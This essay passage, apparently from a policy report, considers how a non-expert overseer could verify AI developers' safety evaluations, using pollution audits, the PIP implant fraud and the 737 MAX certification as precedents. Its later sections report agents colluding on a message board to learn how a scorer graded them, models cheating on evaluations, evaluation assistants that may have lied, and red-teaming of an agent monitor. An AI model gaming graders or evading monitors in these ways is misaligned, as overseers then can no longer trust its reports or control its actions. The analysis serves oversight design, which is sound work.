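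Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared about 31,000 American manufacturing plants in states with and without laws requiring plants to plan how to reduce pollution. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to make changes that stopped pollution at its source, such as replacing a solvent. According to later summaries of the study, the difference was nearly 30% of reported releases and faded after about six years.

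This is encouraging for an overseer that can make companies plan but can't judge the plans. A factory manager who has to trace a chemical through the plant may discover that the company is throwing away material it paid for. The regulator doesn't need to know where the waste is, because the manager finds it and saves money by fixing it. The fading effect fits this explanation, since a plant would make its cheapest improvements first.

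This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's in two ways. First, legislators chose which states had planning laws, so those states may have differed in other ways, such as stronger local pressure against polluters. Second, the plants reported their own releases to the Toxics Release Inventory, a national register, and nobody measured the pollution at Bennear's 31,000 plants as engineers did in Gujarat. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a later working paper on the same kind of law, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant that plans carefully might find releases it had missed and report more, while one that wants to look good might report less.

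In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer studied rules that require companies to plan for food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. They argue that such rules suit industries where companies differ greatly and regulators have trouble monitoring results. AI developers fit this description well, but the argument also implies that required planning is most attractive where it is hardest to find out whether it works.

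An AI developer may also have less to gain from planning than a factory does. A factory saves money when planning uncovers wasted solvent, but a developer that uncovers a dangerous ability in its model may have to delay a release, so it has a reason to look less hard. A duty to plan may still help with problems the developer wants to find anyway, such as weak protection for its model files.

### Approved paperwork and unapproved silicone

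The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. To sell them in the European Union, it needed a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. Manufacturers chose their own notified body, and PIP chose a company in the German group TÜV Rheinland. In October 1997, TÜV approved PIP's quality system, its written procedures for designing, making and checking its products, and later renewed the approval three times. In March 2004, TÜV also approved the implant's design, which specified a medical silicone gel made by the American company NuSil.

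According to the French criminal investigation, PIP began filling implants with an unapproved gel in October 2002. The French medicines agency discovered this during an inspection in March 2010. The gel could cause inflammation, and the implants could rupture early, so health authorities in France and elsewhere advised women to have them removed. Courts later convicted PIP's managers of aggravated deception and fraud.

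TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. In those years it never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud.

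The Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under EU law to make surprise visits, examine products or read business records. But they did have a "duty to be alert", which meant that if they had evidence that a product might break the rules, they had to take all necessary steps to find out whether the certificate should remain in force. According to the court's press release, the judges also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim damages.

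A duty that begins with suspicious evidence has a weakness, because an auditor who looks at less will find less to be suspicious about. The French courts then had to decide what TÜV should have noticed. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault in 2015. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, overturned the 2015 decision in 2018, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounted. In a separate group of claims, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV responsible.

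The most useful detail for a lay overseer is the mismatch between PIP's gel purchases and its implant production, described in the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). PIP's purchases of the approved gel fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 it bought none, but it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. If each implant takes 300 grams of gel, an assumed but plausible figure, PIP needed six tonnes. Auditors had checked the purchasing department during visits that began in November 2004, and they told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. The court called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit.

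TÜV objected that the comparison was harder than it sounded, because an auditor would have had to pick out this gel from many other materials, count the relevant implants, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV argued that this made sense only if the auditor already suspected something, and that the implants' reported rupture rate stayed close to other manufacturers' until late 2009. Although a fall in one year's purchases could have an innocent explanation, a year with no purchases after two years of decline should at least have prompted a question about stock, which someone who knew nothing about silicone could have asked.

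In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the same court listed other warning signs. TÜV's auditors had found large and repeated departures from PIP's approved procedures for sterilising implants and handling complaints. They played these down in their reports and recommended that PIP keep its certificate, while growing steadily closer to the company. The audits had already found evidence of trouble, so more checklists would have added little unless someone else had read the results or the auditors had been less close to PIP.

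The courts disagreed about when TÜV should have acted. The Paris appeal court limited its liability to the period from 1 September 2006, the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The Cour de cassation partly overturned that decision and found the date inconsistent with the evidence from 2004. In a separate ruling, it partly overturned the Aix court's decision and faulted that court for counting TÜV's failings from April 2001, before the fraud had begun.

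Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability. TÜV Rheinland emphasised in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that the court had sent the case to another appeal court, in Lyon, and that the criminal courts had recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud. The text of the rulings fits the newspaper's account better on the question of fault, though TÜV was right that parts of the case remained open.

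TÜV also said that its legal role was to verify PIP's procedures and "not to test the final products". This was a fair description of much of the work, and it meant that patients could learn little from the certificate. The EU has since replaced the old law with *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017). Notified bodies must now visit makers of such devices unannounced at least once every five years and test samples, which adds a small check of the products to the audit of paperwork.

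### A safety analysis that stopped matching the aircraft

PIP hid its gel from its certifier, but the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX failed even though the regulator had its own engineers and its approved process was largely carried out as written. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty reading from a single sensor repeatedly triggered the software. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

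The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, and the law lets it delegate much of the work. Boeing employees with FAA authorisation examined designs and test results on the agency's behalf. Fewer than 50 FAA staff supervised about 1,500 of them. These delegates knew the aircraft far better than an outsider could, but Boeing employed them. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that 39% of respondents to an internal Boeing survey from 2016 said they had perceived undue pressure.

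In its early design, MCAS could move the aircraft's horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2021 that Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents detailing this change. FAA test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general they had not known.

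Boeing later admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the training officials about MCAS. A jury acquitted the one who stood trial. Boeing's documents were also a problem. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found in 2019 that the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. To understand the whole function, an FAA engineer would have had to combine information from several documents. The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed tests were adequate.

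Those tests had a flaw that accurate records would not have revealed. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had simulated unintended MCAS movements without reproducing the sensor failure that could cause them. The test pilots therefore did not face the alarms and conflicting readings that the crews of the two aircraft faced. Boeing assumed in its analysis that a pilot would respond within about four seconds, but the House committee found that one of the company's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

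The inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in the process led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. An auditor who checked only whether they followed the steps could have reported that they did. PIP's auditors could have caught the fraud with arithmetic, but an overseer of the MCAS certification needed to know that a pilot facing several alarms at once behaves differently from one facing a single problem. That kind of knowledge is hard to put on a checklist.

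A rule requiring Boeing to resubmit its safety analysis whenever a number in it changed might still have helped. A clerk could have seen that the figure had changed from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees without knowing what an aircraft's tail does. The FAA's engineers would then have known that their earlier review no longer covered the aircraft, though they would still have had to judge whether 2.5 degrees was safe. The rule would work only if the company filed the new number. Congress has since required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information to the FAA and to analyse such systems as a whole.

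### Why checks drift towards what is easy to check

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power offered a general explanation for failures like TÜV's. He studied Britain, where governments in the 1980s and 1990s extended auditing to hospitals, universities and local services. Auditors could not judge surgery or teaching directly, so they examined the systems managers used to control the work. Managers responded by producing the documents auditors needed. The audits showed that a control system existed and had records, but many outsiders took them as evidence about the surgery or teaching itself.

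Power saw two possible effects of auditing. Some organisations keep the audit apart from their real work, with a compliance office that satisfies the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In others, the audit changes the work itself, as people learn to prefer tasks that leave a good record. When an audit fails, people usually demand more auditing, which may repeat the mistake on a larger scale.

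This explains a good deal about PIP. TÜV approved a quality system, and PIP supplied extensive files showing that it used the approved gel. The files didn't match what the factory was doing, as Power would expect, and patients who trusted the certificate assumed that someone had checked the implants. But the purchasing records were also paperwork, and fairly easy to check. Power's account explains why auditors looked at documents instead of silicone, but not why they overlooked a six-tonne shortfall in those records. The French court's remark about the auditors' growing closeness to PIP is a more convincing explanation for that.

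Power's book interprets many institutions but offers no way to predict which audits will turn into rituals. Gujarat's old system seems to fit his description, since it had forms, qualifications and regular visits but produced little true information. The new system was also an audit, with more measurement and different pay, and pollution fell.

Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model of measured and unmeasured work makes a more precise claim. A worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus:

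pay = *a* + *b* × measured result on the first task

The second task earns no bonus, however well the worker does it. If the two tasks are equally tiring, the worker gives up bonus pay for every hour spent on the second, so with any bonus above zero they put all their effort into the first, measured task. The model also assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, because they would rather be moderately busy than idle. With a flat wage, the worker doesn't mind how that work is divided between the tasks and can follow the employer's wishes.

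Suppose a developer's testing team will willingly spend ten days on an evaluation, split equally between keeping records and eliciting the model's abilities. Suppose also that the evaluation's value is the days spent on one task multiplied by the days spent on the other, so neither task is useful alone. The value is then 5 × 5, or 25. The overseer introduces a fine for every gap in the records, and the team now works twelve days, all of them on records. The overseer sees the team working harder and keeping perfect records, but the evaluation's value has fallen to 12 × 0, or zero.

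Real teams care about their work, so they would rarely drop elicitation altogether. The model still shows why a stronger incentive can make the overall result worse even when it improves performance on the measured task. Holmström and Milgrom's remedies include measuring the neglected task, weakening the incentive on the measured one, and giving the two tasks to different people.

The model fits Boeing better than it fits PIP, whose managers were committing fraud. Boeing's managers could measure cost, delivery dates and the amount of training that airlines would have to buy. The House committee reported that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. Nobody could put a comparable figure on the value of a more thorough analysis of MCAS. Strong rewards for meeting the measurable goals and weak ones for safety analysis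 would draw effort away from the analysis, as the model predicts. But this can't explain why information Boeing had didn't reach the right people at the FAA.

In Gujarat, the remedy was to measure the neglected task. Under the old system, a plant could easily see whether an auditor's report was favourable and the price was low, but nobody measured or rewarded accuracy. The back-checks measured it, so the regulator could pay auditors for it. By the same logic, the auditors may have put less effort into advising plants, which still earned them nothing.

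### What AI evaluation would need

The four cases differ in what outsiders checked and in whether anyone measured the result again.

| | Gujarat, new system | American planning laws | PIP | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders checked | Pollution readings | Mainly that the plant had made a plan | Quality system and design file | Design and test documents, largely through Boeing employees |
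| Who paid those doing the checking | A central fund | Varied by state | The manufacturer | Boeing paid the delegates |
| Second measurement | 20% of readings, at random | None; plants reported their own releases | None until the French inspection in 2010 | FAA pilots flew the aircraft, but key engineers missed the change to MCAS |
| Result | Fewer false reports and less pollution | Lower reported releases | Fraud continued for over seven years | Two crashes |

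Four cases can't prove a general rule, but they suggest what to look for. In the Gujarat reform, people whose income did not depend on the plant took a cheap measurement that both sides accepted. They measured the pollution leaving the plant, which was close to the harm itself, and the regulator had a record of punishing plants with the worst readings. Planning laws seem to have worked with fewer of these conditions because companies could save money by doing what the laws were meant to encourage. PIP and Boeing both had a commercial reason to avoid the findings of a closer check, and an AI developer may have one too in the weeks before a release.

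Back-checks should work better on AI models than on factories in one respect, because a stored model can be tested again unchanged, while a factory's smoke changes from day to day. In the invented biology case, the developer reported that its model solved 82 of 200 tasks, or 41%. An overseer could draw 40 of the tasks at random and have an outside laboratory rerun them on a model with the same fingerprint. If the report is right, the model should solve about 16. If its real score is 62%, it should solve about 25, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times. This would strongly test whether the developer reported its results honestly, provided the laboratory has access to the model and uses the same settings.

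A gap between two results is weaker evidence of misconduct in AI evaluation than in pollution auditing. Dust has an agreed unit and a standard method of measurement, so when an auditor in Gujarat reported far less of it than the engineers found, the auditor had probably cheated or skipped the work. AI evaluators still argue about what their scores mean. If an outside laboratory gets 62% from a model on which the developer got 41%, the developer may have lied, or the laboratory may have used better settings, such as better prompts. METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from a single set of runs, depending on how it counted the model's cheating.

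This would also undermine a bonus for accuracy. Gujarat could reward auditors for matching the back-check because the back-check was close to the truth. If an overseer paid AI evaluators for matching each other, they would earn the most by using the same familiar methods. An evaluator who found a new way to bring out a dangerous ability would report an outlying score and lose the bonus. The overseer could instead pay more for higher scores on dangerous tasks, but evaluators might then train the model on the test until the score was a poor measure of its abilities.

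AI audits would also be more expensive than Gujarat's, and there would be fewer results to back-check. Gujarat's fee of 45,000 rupees was about $900 at the time, while Brundage and colleagues put even their lightest AI audit at $300,000 or more. The Gujarat trial produced more than 13,000 audit readings. With a 20% chance of a back-check on each reading, an auditor who falsified ten would have had a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of facing at least one. At the same rate, an evaluator who falsified the results for two models in a year would face a 36% chance. An overseer with enough laboratories and time could raise this to 100% by back-checking every release.

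A factory can cheat on a dust reading by switching on its filters when it expects an inspector. Surprise visits work well against this, but less well against a model that recognises a test from the wording of the task. The biology score is also a less direct measure of harm than a dust reading. A second laboratory that repeats the same 200 tasks will get much the same score, even if the tasks poorly predict what an amateur could do with the model's help.

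The researchers in Gujarat could go back six months later and measure the pollution. The equivalent for AI would be to count the attacks or accidents that a model had helped cause, but these may be very rare and hard to trace to any one model. An overseer that introduced back-checks could probably find out within a year or two whether developers' reports had become more accurate, but it might take far longer to learn whether the models had become less dangerous.

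## Experts acting for an overseer who is not one

A back-check is useful only if someone competent takes the second measurement, and a lay overseer needs someone else to do that. It can hire experts to rerun some of the developer's tests, rely on evaluators who work inside the company, have experts with opposed interests argue over the evidence, or protect employees who report what they know. Each option replaces some of the overseer's trust in the developer with trust in somebody else.

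### Rerunning a sample of the tests

Suppose a developer files 40 test results in a year and four of them are false. The overseer picks four of the 40 at random and pays an independent laboratory to rerun them. The chance that it has picked only honest results is

36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 ≈ 0.64

so the laboratory has about a 36% chance of finding at least one false result, assuming that a rerun always exposes one. The chance depends on how many results are false and how many the laboratory reruns:

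| Results rerun | 1 of 40 is false | 4 of 40 are false | 10 of 40 are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| 10 | 25% | 70% | 96% |
| 20 | 50% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Even a 36% chance of being caught may deter a developer if one false result means the laboratory reruns all 40 at the developer's expense. The overseer can also deliberately choose some of the results to be rerun. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), outside assessors seldom rerun everything and usually concentrate on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. An overseer without expertise can see that a score of 118 is close to a limit of 120 but needs an expert to recognize a surprising score.

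The laboratory needs a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the marking scheme, and developers don't always provide them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. Scores also vary from run to run, so the overseer has to decide beforehand how large a gap counts as a discrepancy.

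Rerunning tests catches misreporting, but an honest developer's results will pass every rerun even if the tests are bad. The Forum, whose members are AI developers, describes two other kinds of confirmation that bear more directly on whether the model is dangerous. In a methodology review, experts read the design of a test and ask, for example, whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. This can expose a bad test but will miss mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test. In a holistic review, experts follow the developer's reasoning from its results to its conclusion that the model is safe, looking for weak steps and unstated assumptions.

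An overseer that pays for "independent confirmation" should specify whether it wants a rerun, a methodology review or a holistic review. It can compare the two scores itself after a rerun, but after either kind of review it has only the experts' opinion.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some dangers don't show up in a test of the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the argument, but METR had already shown some of the benefits. Charnock and colleagues describe how, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several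 previously unknown weaknesses. An outside laboratory with access only to the model's answers could not have examined that system.

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models, staff and records. The chief executives who pledged in September to host such evaluators promised them access like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues interpret this as the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, with a stated reason for every refusal. They want evaluators to work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months.

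The companies differ in how far they have gone towards this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of its first four groups but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged.

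METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest public account of what outsiders can learn this way. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, records of what an agent did and how it reasoned. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them more material. By the end of six days they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another on an improvised message board. They had also spoken in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers.

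The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how an automated scorer would grade their work. To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. A lay overseer could not have traced the messages itself, but it can understand the result and ask other evaluators for a similar figure.

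The terms limited what the investigators could conclude. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and both sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or whether its planned remedies would work. The investigators could not query the main model, and they could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not retrieve it themselves. The Decoder reported that METR had acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

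The three investigators could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack. These assistants made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. METR could not rule out that the assistants had lied. Anyone who relies on the report therefore relies partly on an OpenAI model's account of what OpenAI's models did.

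Even a sound finding is of little use if nobody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) draws on 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, and identifies 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of a wider set of 211 adverse findings, but took binding action in only one case.

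The study counts a company that quietly fixed a fault as one that did not respond, so companies may have acted on more findings than it suggests. A lay overseer could end this uncertainty by keeping a list of findings, setting a date for the developer's reply to each one, and asking the evaluator to confirm that each fix worked.

### Experts who want opposite outcomes

Courts often hear experts chosen by the opposing sides. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), worked out when such a contest protects a decision-maker who knows little about the subject. In their model, the parties know the relevant facts and can withhold them but can't lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they report.

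A decision-maker can sometimes rely on a single interested party for information by assuming the worst about anything that party leaves out. If the developer reports the biology scores for two settings and omits the third, the overseer treats the third as a fail. The developer then has a reason to report any score that passes. But the overseer has to know there was a third setting, and a layperson often doesn't know what a developer could have tested.

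Competition can make up for this lack of knowledge. Suppose the overseer believes whatever it hears and must allow or block a release. The developer wants the release and a critic wants to stop it. Whichever decision the full facts support, one of the two wants that decision and has the evidence to justify it. Under these conditions, the overseer makes the same decision it would have made with all the facts.

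AI evaluation meets these conditions poorly:

- The critic has to know the facts, but the developer holds most of them and is unlikely to admit someone whose aim is to stop its release.
- The overseer has to be able to verify what each side says. It can verify that a run scored 41%, but not that no better prompts exist.
- The parties must really want opposite outcomes. A rival developer gains if the release is late, but it may also want a lenient rule for its own next model.
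- The overseer must be able to make the right decision once it has all the facts. A layperson may hear every relevant result and still not know what the results imply.

The last condition matters most to a lay overseer, because even a fierce contest between experts only reveals facts that somebody was hiding. The overseer can partly avoid this problem by asking the critics for a demonstration. It could offer a team of experts a bonus if they get the model above the 60% limit in the biology test, using tasks they have not seen. If the developer scored 41% and the team scores 63%, an overseer with no training in biology can see that the first test missed something. The bonus would do little to uncover flaws that don't affect the score, such as tasks that are a poor guide to laboratory work.

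### Employees who know what the file leaves out

An employee may know about a test that was run on a separate account, or remember the meeting at which someone proposed dropping a test. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the cases exposed by staff or outsiders, employees revealed roughly one in six and auditors roughly one in ten. About four in five of the employees who gave their names said they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

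California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. But SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people in the company with authority over the employee or the problem, not reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

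A dispute at OpenAI shows how difficult this can be for staff who deal with evaluators. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report.

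Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quoted him as adding that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. The three warned that their dismissals were frightening former colleagues.

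OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising concerns. It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company also described a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed in an open letter. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It said it agreed with their recommendations and would continue to bring in outside assessors. METR declined to comment.

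The public statements don't settle which account is right. An overseer could make a future dispute easier to resolve by requiring the developer to name the employees who serve as the evaluators' contacts and put in writing what they may share. If the developer later wanted to dismiss one of them, it would have to give written reasons and show its evidence in confidence to an independent employment lawyer, who would need no knowledge of AI. The developer could still dismiss staff for misconduct.

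The overseer would still have to judge what an employee reports. It can ask for the log to check a claim that run 14 finished without crashing, but it needs an expert again to judge a claim that the biology tasks are too easy to fail.

### Who selects, pays, dismisses and may publish

A layperson can't easily tell whether an evaluator is right, but can find out whether the evaluator is independent. The contract should show who chose the evaluator, who pays, who can end the work and who decides what the public may read. The AI arrangements of 2026 compare as follows.

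| | METR at OpenAI, July and August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays | METR, apart from about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models | METR's standard policy is to take no payment for such assessments | Anthropic |
| Who can end the access | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who may publish | METR, after OpenAI removes non-public information | METR | Unsettled in October; Anthropic reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports |

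The last row was still in dispute that month. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before had controlled their own conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text.

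On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out five conditions in an open letter whose signatories include many evaluators:

- The evaluators are independent and control what they write. The developer does not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment depends on their findings.
- Each developer hosts several evaluation organisations and lets them say where they disagree.
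- The evaluators disclose their methods, findings and access. They can speak freely to the developer's board, and redactions are limited in time and purpose.
- The developer does not retaliate over unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding is secure even if they produce some.
- The evaluators have the same access as senior staff who do similar work.

An overseer with no technical knowledge could check most of this list. For example, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anyone can see that this business exists, though whether it is "significant" is arguable.

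The conditions leave some pressures in place. The developer can still choose the evaluator and pay it a fixed fee, and an evaluator that wants another contract next year has a reason to be lenient. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer to grant access. METR admits that when it made judgement calls in drafting and redacting the Hugging Face report, it considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, though it stands by its conclusions.

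Measures to protect trade secrets can also weaken independence. According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators have discussed having a developer's staff observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. An employee may say less with a colleague listening, and a small evaluator that can serve only one developer will depend on it more. The overseer could limit one of these pressures by getting the evaluator's draft before the developer sees it. Anyone could then compare the draft with the published report and ask for the reason for each change.

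### Bodies that could choose the experts

An overseer could leave the choice of experts to a body that neither it nor the developer controls. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) ask how evaluators could be financially independent of the companies they examine without burdening taxpayers. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues work for evaluation organisations, so they have a stake in the answer.

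One option is for every developer to pay into a fund whose managers assign and pay the evaluators, much as the central fund did in the Gujarat trial. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the lightest kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so 20 audits a year would cost $6 million to $12 million. Contributions should be compulsory, since the largest contributor to a voluntary fund could threaten to leave. A shared fund removes the evaluator's fear of losing a client, but somebody still has to decide which evaluators are competent.

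Accreditation is meant to settle that question before the work begins. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the version of SB 813 that California enacted in September 2026 lets an organisation earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. It does not require developers to use a designated organisation. Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five such organisations. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. Legislators acknowledge in many of these laws and bills that agreed standards don't yet exist, so the licensing agency would have to rely on general guidance and expert advice. A licence also shows only that an organisation could do good work when it applied.

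An "auditor of auditors" checks other auditors' work directly. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Its inspectors reopen selected audits and check whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion. In 2023 they found significant shortcomings in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors choose many audits for their apparent risk, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but the figure still shows that licensed professionals with detailed standards often fall short. An equivalent for AI would need its own technical staff, perhaps from a government institute, and the right to rerun an evaluator's tests.

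Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body for AI, and the American nuclear industry has a comparable one. Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, and it sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each one. These inspectors know the work and can speak frankly, partly because the institute keeps its reports confidential. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argued that the arrangement works because an accident at one plant would threaten the whole industry.

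AI developers share some of the regional power companies' interest in avoiding a disaster, but they compete with each other much more directly. They would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect an unreleased model, and might all prefer a lenient standard. The nuclear institute also had the backing of a strong regulator. The institute pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve for years, but the company's top executives left only in 1988, after the government had shut the plant and the institute had complained to the board. An AI industry body would also need somebody outside the industry to act when a member ignored it, and a lay overseer with the power to block a release could do this.

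### How a layperson can judge the experts

An overseer that can't judge the tests probably can't judge the experts or the people who license them either, so adding another layer of experts seems only to repeat the problem.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) that a layperson who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. The overseer therefore doesn't always need to follow an expert's reasoning if the expert makes predictions that anyone can check later.

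An overseer could ask evaluators for such predictions, each with a date and a probability. An evaluator might predict whether another laboratory will get the model above 60% on the biology test within three months, or whether users will break a particular safeguard. The overseer would need many predictions to tell good evaluators from lucky ones. An evaluator who is right 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right, but less than a 1% chance of getting at least 45 out of 50.

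The track record has to cover questions that evaluators can get wrong. If one model in 100 is dangerous, an evaluator who calls every model safe will be right 99% of the time. That evaluator could work for years before anyone noticed the reports were worthless, and would be wrong about the dangerous model, which is the one the overseer most needs to know about.

A layperson can also see whether experts agree, but their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached it independently. Suppose two experts must say whether a test is sound, and each is right 80% of the time. If they judge independently and agree, the chance that they are right is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If they agree because they learned the same method from the same teacher, that chance may be no higher than 80%. Goldman makes the same point about a guru whose followers repeat whatever he says. The overseer should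 therefore ask where the experts trained, who has employed them and whether they saw each other's answers before giving their own.

When experts disagree, the overseer can ask them to agree on an experiment that would settle the matter, since it can't simply side with the majority. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this adversarial collaboration. If one expert thinks short written tasks predict laboratory success and another does not, each could write down in advance what result from a trial with volunteers would change their mind. The overseer can then make sure the trial takes place and hold both experts to what they wrote. A trial like this could take months, so the overseer also needs a rule for what the developer may do in the meantime.

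The overseer can test experts more directly by planting errors. In a study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into each of several papers, and reviewers for a medical journal found about three on average. Planted errors can also help the overseer estimate how many real errors the experts missed. If an evaluator finds six of ten planted errors and nine real ones, the evaluator seems to catch about 60% of errors. The file then probably had about 15 real errors (9 ÷ 0.6), of which about six remain. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

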